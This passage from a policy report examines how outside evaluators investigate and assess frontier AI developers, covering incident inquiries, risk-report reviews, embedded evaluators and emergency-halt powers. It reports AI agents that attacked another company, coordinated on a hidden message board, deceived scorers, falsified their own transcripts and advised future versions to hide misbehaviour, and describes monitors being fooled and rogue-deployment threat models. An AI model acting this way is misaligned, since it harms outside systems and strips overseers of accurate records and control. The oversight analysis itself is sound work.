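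Anthropic still had the models from its own incidents, so it could rerun them to test its first explanation. In one case described in its published assessment, Claude Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test that it had been told was cut off from the internet. The connection was open, and the model uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, from which 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this and described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Later its researchers restarted the model partway through the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls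 the behaviour reckless and the reasoning biased, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what it wrote. An investigator with only the transcripts could easily have stopped at the July explanation.

At OpenAI, access improved as the inquiry went on. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion, so they could learn a lot about the break-in but less about what else the agents were doing. For the third and last visit, they got 1,196 transcripts, picked by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. The extra time also helped them correct a mistake. During the first two visits, they thought a label that kept appearing on the board referred to a phase of a large project, but on the third they learned that it was an agent's name, usually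 that of one of the main organisers.

The investigators could ask for records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The researchers they interviewed described their impressions of the agents' behaviour and explained how OpenAI had put the datasets together. Wijk and colleagues found the researchers forthcoming, which mattered because outsiders can hardly request a dataset if no one tells them it exists.

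The transcripts were also too long for three people to read in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. "I would say that the dominant thing was it was very credulous," Wijk said of the AI analysis, according to The Indian Express. He and his colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, although they noticed no case of it.

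They also believed that the job would have been impossible in the time available without AI, which is hard to dispute. Using another developer's model would have reduced the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system process some of its most sensitive data. An open model running on OpenAI's own machines might be a workable compromise, though the model would perhaps be less capable. Giving people more time to check the results would help regardless of which model does the reading.

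### Finding causes and checking remedies

The inquiry explained the immediate causes fairly well. The hacking test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents at once and let some run for days. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across the message board, where they found others in the same position. They wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they put great effort into deceiving a check that OpenAI had not set up.

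This largely answers the question OpenAI had added about the test's design, but it doesn't explain why the agents responded to an impossible task by attacking another company. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had in some cases learned in training to collaborate with other agents, which could explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers on the board. The investigators could not follow this up, because the terms excluded the origins of the behaviour in training. The terms also excluded the questions of whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other conditions. Overall, the terms directed attention to the circumstances of the test and away from how OpenAI had trained its models.

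Even with full access, investigators may not find a single cause. Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning by searching its training data and comparing its production models back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples of the reasoning in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward them. Its best guess was that newer training environments had reduced the problem in later models. A mandate that required a definite root cause by a fixed date would encourage investigators to claim more than they knew. An early report on conduct, followed by a longer study of causes, fits METR's framework and the evidence so far.

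The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies. When the investigators released their report, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report that included a plan to strengthen security and incident response. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. Readers therefore had a detailed outside account of what had gone wrong, but no independent assessment of whether OpenAI's plan would fix it.

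Anthropic's assessment suggests what checking a remedy could involve. The company rebuilt parts of its incidents as tests. In one replication, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also ran its new monitoring systems on the original transcripts. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Wijk described much the same weakness in his analysis agents. An evaluator could run such tests independently and repeat them some months later to see whether the fixes had held. The results so far are Anthropic's own, and the company is cautious about how well a simulated test predicts real-world behaviour.

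### Publishing the findings

OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work in broad outline from the start, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. That cut is harder to accept than the others because the inquiry had already had to leave out training.

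Wijk and colleagues opened the report with a statement on redactions. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important, but they at least learn that something is missing and roughly where. Without such a statement, a company could quietly cut the worst finding and still advertise an outside inquiry.

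OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of this is ordinary fact-checking, and a company that knows its own systems will catch real errors, but changes to emphasis and tone are more delicate. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues disclosed that METR's need to stay on good terms with developers, and the worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, had influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. The disclosure helps readers, and it is good evidence that an evaluator who depends on companies for future access can't write quite as freely as one with a legal right to it.

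### How independent the inquiry was

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the terms. The Times article pointed out that the agents had been hacking through various systems for two months, while the inquiry focused on one week. OpenAI had formally set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which still excluded the earlier message boards in training and the continued compromise of its own infrastructure after 13 July. Arnold and Llerena, two experts from the policy group LawAI, wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent", as Common Dreams reported. In the critics' view, OpenAI chose the questions and the dates, approved the text, and then got credit for submitting to outside scrutiny.

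The investigators answered that early access is very valuable. OpenAI's staff made time for outsiders during an unusually busy period, while the company was still working out what had happened. When the investigators complained about the data, OpenAI supplied more and invited them back. The investigators believed this set an excellent precedent. OpenAI's spokesperson also stressed that the company had invited the investigators into its offices.

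This reply has considerable merit. A company that wanted only a favourable report could have ended the investigation after the first two days, when the investigators knew much less. The report they eventually published was damaging. It found that hundreds of agents had organised an attack without the company noticing, and that some had falsified their own records. The findings on how the agents behaved that week therefore deserve a fair amount of trust.

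But OpenAI controlled the access, and expanded it only for the questions already agreed. The additional transcripts did not extend the inquiry to the training data, the safeguards or the remedies. The inquiry is a good model for how outside researchers can independently analyze a complicated incident, but a poor one for deciding what they should study, because its agenda was much less independent. Another company could accept the same arrangement, leave out the most damaging question, and still call the result independent.

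### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR wider terms. The investigation covers four incidents, all from misconfigured cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic, METR may examine transcripts from outside the periods in which the incidents occurred, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both sides must consent to an extension, so Anthropic could still refuse one. These terms are a considerable improvement on the six days and fixed window at OpenAI.

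The inquiry led Anthropic to find a fourth incident before METR had reported anything. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents on 30 July after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. The set included an incident from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. The company might have found the fourth incident without METR, but its staff looked again because they had to hand over a complete set of records.

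Tom's Guide reported that METR was still investigating in early October, and METR's list of publications on 23 November contained no report on the incidents. METR's 5 November report, which followed 11 weeks at Anthropic, covered AI's role in speeding up the company's research and was separate from this inquiry, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The detailed findings published so far about the Claude incidents are therefore Anthropic's own, and METR has not yet confirmed or disputed the diagnosis of recklessness and biased reasoning. METR had said that a thorough inquiry could take months, so the wait alone does not indicate a problem.

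### The comparison with air crash investigation

People who want a stronger system often point to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates aircraft accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. The NTSB determines the probable cause and recommends changes. The power to write aviation safety rules, ground aircraft and fine airlines belongs to a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which can reject the NTSB's recommendations. The NTSB's mandate is therefore narrow in the sense that it has little power to act on what it finds.

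The board's power to investigate is much stronger. The law lets it investigate without an airline's invitation. Operators must report accidents and preserve the wreckage and records. The board can inspect these, interview staff, and issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. It also decides what its final report says. The Hugging Face investigators had none of these powers. They could not compel OpenAI to save a model, hand over training data or produce a witness, and they could not publish non-public details over its objection. No official body had to reply to their recommendations, whereas the Department of Transportation must reply to the NTSB's in writing.

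The NTSB routinely brings manufacturers and airlines into its crash inquiries because they know the aircraft best, so OpenAI's involvement was not a flaw in itself. The difference is that the NTSB stays in charge and can require companies to cooperate when they stop doing so willingly.

AI incidents are also harder to investigate than aircraft crashes. An AI system may be able to alter the records of its own behaviour, and investigators may need a similar system to help interpret the evidence. The NTSB can build on decades of accident reports, while researchers are still learning how to trace an AI system's behaviour back to its training. With legal powers, investigators would have obtained the missing evidence at OpenAI, but they might still not have been able to explain it.

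Arnold and Llerena argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's conduct. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved with its own staff, and work with outside experts such as METR. This seems better than giving subpoena power to a private nonprofit, which would lack the public accountability that usually comes with it. The government body would open the case, secure the evidence and set the scope, and evaluators would do most of the technical work.

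Creating such a body would take legislation. Until then, a developer could agree in advance to preserve evidence as soon as it suspects an incident, to let evaluators widen the scope where the evidence warrants it, and to allow a later visit to check remedies. These promises would have improved the Hugging Face inquiry a good deal. But a developer would still have reason to break them after a seriously damaging incident, when an investigator most needs the power to compel cooperation.

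## Safety assessment

In a safety assessment, evaluators look for danger before anything has gone wrong, or before anyone has noticed that it has. Unlike incident investigators, they have no known event to start from, so the assessment depends heavily on how much of the company they can see. Outsiders have tried four forms, roughly from least to most access: testing a model shortly before its release, reviewing a developer's risk report on its own models, assessing the whole company for a limited time, and working inside it continuously.

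### Testing a model before release

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with more access than it had to GPT-4 three years earlier (METR 2026). OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about the company's main safety claims. METR tried to measure the model's performance on its standard set of software tasks, but found that the result depended heavily on METR's own judgement calls. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account before publication.

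A test like this can prove that a model can do something, because one genuine success is enough, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Outside tests also check the developer's methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes open-ended assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods to see whether the developer's safety conclusions hold up under a different approach.

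Outside evaluators may not test the same version of a model that the public gets. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that in its own tests the final set-up blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test that final set-up. The institute has as much technical skill as any evaluator in the field, but it lacked the opportunity. A mandate could provide it by requiring the developer to hold a release until evaluators have retested any safeguard it changed.

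Extra time would not answer Apollo's objection that pre-release tests come too late for risks from internal use. The Indian Express reported that between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it kept in-house and used to speed up its own research. A duty to test models before release would not have applied to them. METR argued in a January 2025 post in its *Updates* that pre-deployment testing is an inadequate framework for managing AI risk. That seems right for dangers that arise inside the company. For dangers from public use, such as help with a biological weapon, testing the finished model still provides the most direct evidence available.

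### Reviewing the developer's own risk report

A risk report is a developer's written argument that its models pose an acceptable level of risk. An outside reviewer checks whether the evidence supports that argument. METR's first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (March 2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text.

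METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could accelerate work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule out the danger, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

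METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in that survey. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it close to zero. Respondents were also told at the top of the survey that it would help Anthropic decide whether the model had reached a higher level of danger under the company's safety policy, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

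Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. While corresponding with Anthropic about this, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

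METR also objected to the report's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and treated this as enough to show that the risk was low. But AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it fully, for instance by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have detected this. The objection looked stronger six months later, when METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while people were still in charge.

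METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so the company made its decision on a case that an outside reviewer later found inadequate. Anthropic was right, as far as anyone can tell, but a reviewer who reports three months after a release can improve only later release decisions.

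The review changed the public record. Anthropic was expected to correct the miscounted answer, and METR kept the original review public alongside an updated version that accounted for the correction. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review and to redact sensitive information, but did neither. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redaction in future. The veto still applied in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of Anthropic's next report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report.

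Reading a risk report takes few resources and can show whether a developer reasons well about its own models. Reviewers can spot a weak survey or a missing step in the argument without visiting the company's offices. They are much less likely to find evidence the developer left out, because the developer decides what the report covers and supplies most of the material.

### Assessing a whole company for a limited time

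METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR chose the questions itself. The assessment was entity-based, meaning that it examined how each company used and monitored its AI and was not tied to the release of any model. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

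Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which non-public details METR could disclose, METR wrote a single public report.

METR organised its findings into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes some of the evidence for each. To judge means, METR used benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were markedly weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or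 exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power.

Part of the evidence on opportunity came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as it could with a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment that spring, but could not have kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

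The report also drew on 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own tests of the models the companies had shared, 24 came from public documents, and the companies privately contributed only two. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. None involved an agent effectively disabling its monitors or erasing evidence from its logs. By July, however, OpenAI's agents were falsifying entries in their own transcripts.

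The 44 cases do not measure how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own tests and picked the ones that looked most interesting. The cases also do not show which company has the worst models. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the 24 public incidents and an OpenAI blog post for the other three, which probably reflects how much each company publishes. METR said it could not rule out much more severe incidents that the companies had missed or not reported. A mandate requiring developers to hand over their incident logs would make a collection like this far more informative.

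The four companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices were probably sensible in a pilot that needed the companies' goodwill, but they made the report less useful to an official who wanted to know which developer to worry about.

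Any company could also withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies finished the exercise, but readers cannot know whether a fifth left after seeing a bad draft. The companies that stayed could have left at any point, and METR says its need for good working relationships influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. METR offered the right to withdraw because it could not make anyone take part, and a legal duty to participate would remove that reason.

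A time-limited assessment also goes out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to shut down within months, and planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its general warning was a good one, but OpenAI's agents began using their unsanctioned message boards and attacked Hugging Face after the first assessment ended and before the second began.

### More access, more redactions

METR's assessment that autumn examined one company, Anthropic, in more depth. The work ran from mid-August to late October and drew on internal data and staff interviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

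METR also had access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public report had said that AI was speeding up research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. A reviewer with only the public report could not have known how uncertain the company was.

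The public could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would harm the company commercially and help others go faster.

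McCandlish's second reason has merit, because outsiders who worry that AI research is moving too fast should not want an evaluator to publish instructions for speeding it up. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Giving a government reader the right to see the full text would mostly solve this problem without revealing anything to competitors. The FRONTIER Act would create such a right for licensed verifiers' reports.

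### Anthropic's three tiers

An embedded evaluator can notice a problem as it develops, follow it from one team to another, and return a month later to see whether anyone has fixed it. It can also check whether a company keeps its promises, which is hard to do from documents the company has selected.

Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and employee-level access to internal systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. METR may publish findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working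 on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio began here, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.
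- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

The tiers let a new evaluator earn trust and let Anthropic try one out before letting it see more. But Anthropic also decides who gets promoted, so a first-tier evaluator that hopes to move up has a reason not to upset the company, which can also block its report. A mandate could keep the tiers but let someone else decide promotions, and it could give evaluators in every tier the right to publish.

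Press accounts differ on whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, says METR has no access to any of the three. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, says Anthropic may redact them from METR's reports, in which case METR could still use the architecture to reach a judgement. An evaluator can do a great deal without customer data, but architecture matters more, because METR's spring assessment relied partly on architectural information to conclude that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

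Developers have reason to be cautious about what they share. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed no sensitive information was accessed in either incident. Letting evaluators work on the developer's own hardware, as Anthropic does, reduces this risk and has little downside for the evaluator.

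The terms improved during the negotiations. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published proposals asking developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

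### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its scheme a month later, on 16 November. It signed separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

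| Evaluator | Question | Length | Access | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards notice? | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two public reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
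| METR | What misbehaviour appears in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour its own tests missed? | Not reported | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Public findings after redaction |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they fail to cover? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | No public results about models used only internally |
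| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Not reported | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo's pilot is the most fully described. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

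OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. Overall, these are better reporting terms than the Hugging Face investigators had.

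The rule on publishing what employees say is much more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumour and honest mistakes, but it also means Apollo may be unable to report something an employee describes if no document records it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm information, which helps somewhat because a report full of refusals would make OpenAI look bad.

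METR has more freedom within a smaller scope. It can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, but only for the one training run. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope is smaller. The two also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but had not yet settled its scope. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had reported several new weaknesses in those systems after three weeks of testing.

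Goodfire's pilot has the deepest technical access but is the hardest to count as outside scrutiny. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model, so letting Goodfire study a model's internals looks like an advance. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought the pilot looked a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will tell the public relatively little about how safe they are.

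### How the pilots compare with Altman's pledge

In September Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators with "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four would have access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed really able to talk to employees. According to NPR's report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

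The list may leave out the people most worth hearing from. The Hugging Face investigators relied on researchers who were willing to tell them which data existed. An employee is unlikely to raise a concern about a manager's decision if the company must first learn of the conversation, especially after OpenAI fired three safety staff that autumn. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what evaluators learn informally. That makes the rule more workable, but OpenAI still learns who wants to talk.

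Mowshowitz raised a problem that is probably more basic, which is that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the first purpose Amodei gave for embedding evaluators, and the one Altman said he would match. Even if Apollo established that a model did not attempt subversion and METR found every failure in a training run, they might not learn whether managers ignored a warning or skipped a promised review. Evaluators would learn more about that from reading Slack than from testing another set of checkpoints.

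OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. It says that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. According to ITPro, OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord does not specify access, length or publication. Apollo has also called its pilot an ambitious first step, but TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo still considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment.

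The pilots are valuable, and some give outsiders technical material they rarely saw before, but they do not meet the pledge. They cover agreed questions and selected models, and those with a stated length last a few weeks or months. This makes them more like time-limited assessments on the company's premises than continuous embedding. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired employees, thought OpenAI was quietly walking the promise back. OpenAI has set no date or conditions for granting employee-like access, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it is starting slowly or backing away from the pledge.

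### Six people and the bank-examiner comparison

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, as Amodei did in September. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and procedures refined over decades, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with employee-level access. He still preferred the arrangement to having none.

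Krell is right about coverage. Six people cannot read everything a company of Anthropic's size produces, and AI can only partly compensate, as the credulous analysis agents in the Hugging Face inquiry showed. A clean report from METR would therefore be weak evidence that nothing was wrong in the parts of the company METR had not examined.

Small teams have been much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. One METR researcher found ways past Anthropic's monitors in three weeks, and three investigators at OpenAI reconstructed the behaviour of hundreds of agents in six days. An embedded team can also check a specific promise by sampling. If Anthropic says it reviews every high-risk training run in advance, METR can pick ten runs and ask for the reviews. Anthropic does not know which ten METR will choose, so it has a reason to do every review properly. METR could show the limits of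 its coverage by listing in each report the teams, models and promises it did and did not examine.

Krell suggested judging Anthropic by whether it increases the number of embedded staff as its models become more capable. That test is reasonable, but even with more staff, METR would lack the legal powers of the bank examiners to whom it has been compared. Bank examiners work for a public authority. The law entitles them to see a bank's records, and their regulator can order the bank to change its practices. Examiners usually keep their findings confidential, so METR's right to publish gives the public information that bank supervision does not. However, METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. If it finds a training run that it considers dangerous, it can tell the company and the public, but it cannot force the company to stop.

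## Emergency halt

An evaluator working inside a developer may find something too urgent to wait for a report, such as a test in which agents are breaking into another company's servers. Leicht's remit includes a red button for such cases. But people use that phrase for different powers, and the choice of power affects both how much harm a halt can prevent and how much harm a false alarm does.

### Four powers called a red button

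The phrase can refer to any of these:

- An alert goes to an official who has the authority to intervene and decides whether to use it.
- A public recommendation to stop leaves the developer free to carry on, but it has to do so in the open.
- A temporary order stops the work at once and lapses after a fixed period unless somebody confirms it.
- A release block keeps a model off the market until the developer satisfies whoever holds the power.

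An alert, a temporary order and a release block differ most when nobody makes a decision. If an official receives an alert and hesitates, the work continues. A temporary order stops the work, but the work resumes if nobody confirms the order. A blocked model stays unreleased if nobody reviews it. Delay therefore favours the developer under an alert and hurts it under a release block, with the temporary order in between.

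Leicht proposes the alert, in which embedded evaluators would call someone in government, who would then have to make a "discrete decision" before anything else happened. But that official may have no lawful way to stop the work. Leicht admits that the White House's hold over developers depends on their reluctance to find out what happens if they refuse, and that this is "not precisely constitutional". He expects companies to comply anyway because they don't want a lawsuit before going public. That is a reasonable expectation for a request to admit some investigators, but a company might resist much harder if asked to abandon its most valuable training run.

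At Anthropic, METR already has something close to the power to publicly recommend a halt, because it can publish its findings without approval. But the findings must first go through a redaction process, which is slow for an emergency, and a public warning about a dangerous flaw can also help attackers find it.

### Amodei's proposal to block releases

Amodei had asked for the release block in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model did not meet high safety standards, he thought the government should be able to have its release "blocked or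 reversed". The power would cover only those four risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

In this scheme, the government decides whether to act, using evidence from the evaluator. Anthropic (2026) gave more detailed options in a framework published with the essay. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, hired an evaluator that was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model as deployed. The remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

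One of the framework's best ideas is to treat a rushed evaluation as grounds for a block. SecureBio got four days with OpenAI's Astra and could do little except say that the time was short. If short access could delay a launch, the developer would have a strong reason to allow enough time from the start.

Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency. One is to make it go to court for every remedy. The exception would be imminent catastrophic risks, where a provisional remedy could take effect first and end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another is to forbid the agency to act on its own judgement of the risk. This would protect developers from a hostile official, but it would also give an evaluator's finding much of the weight of a veto. The framework gives evaluators the developer's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and answers to reasonable questions. That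 is much less than employee-level access, and evaluators whose findings can stop a launch probably need more.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would lead critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The rules would exempt smaller developers, but a challenger that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research would have to meet the same standards as Anthropic with less experience in meeting them.

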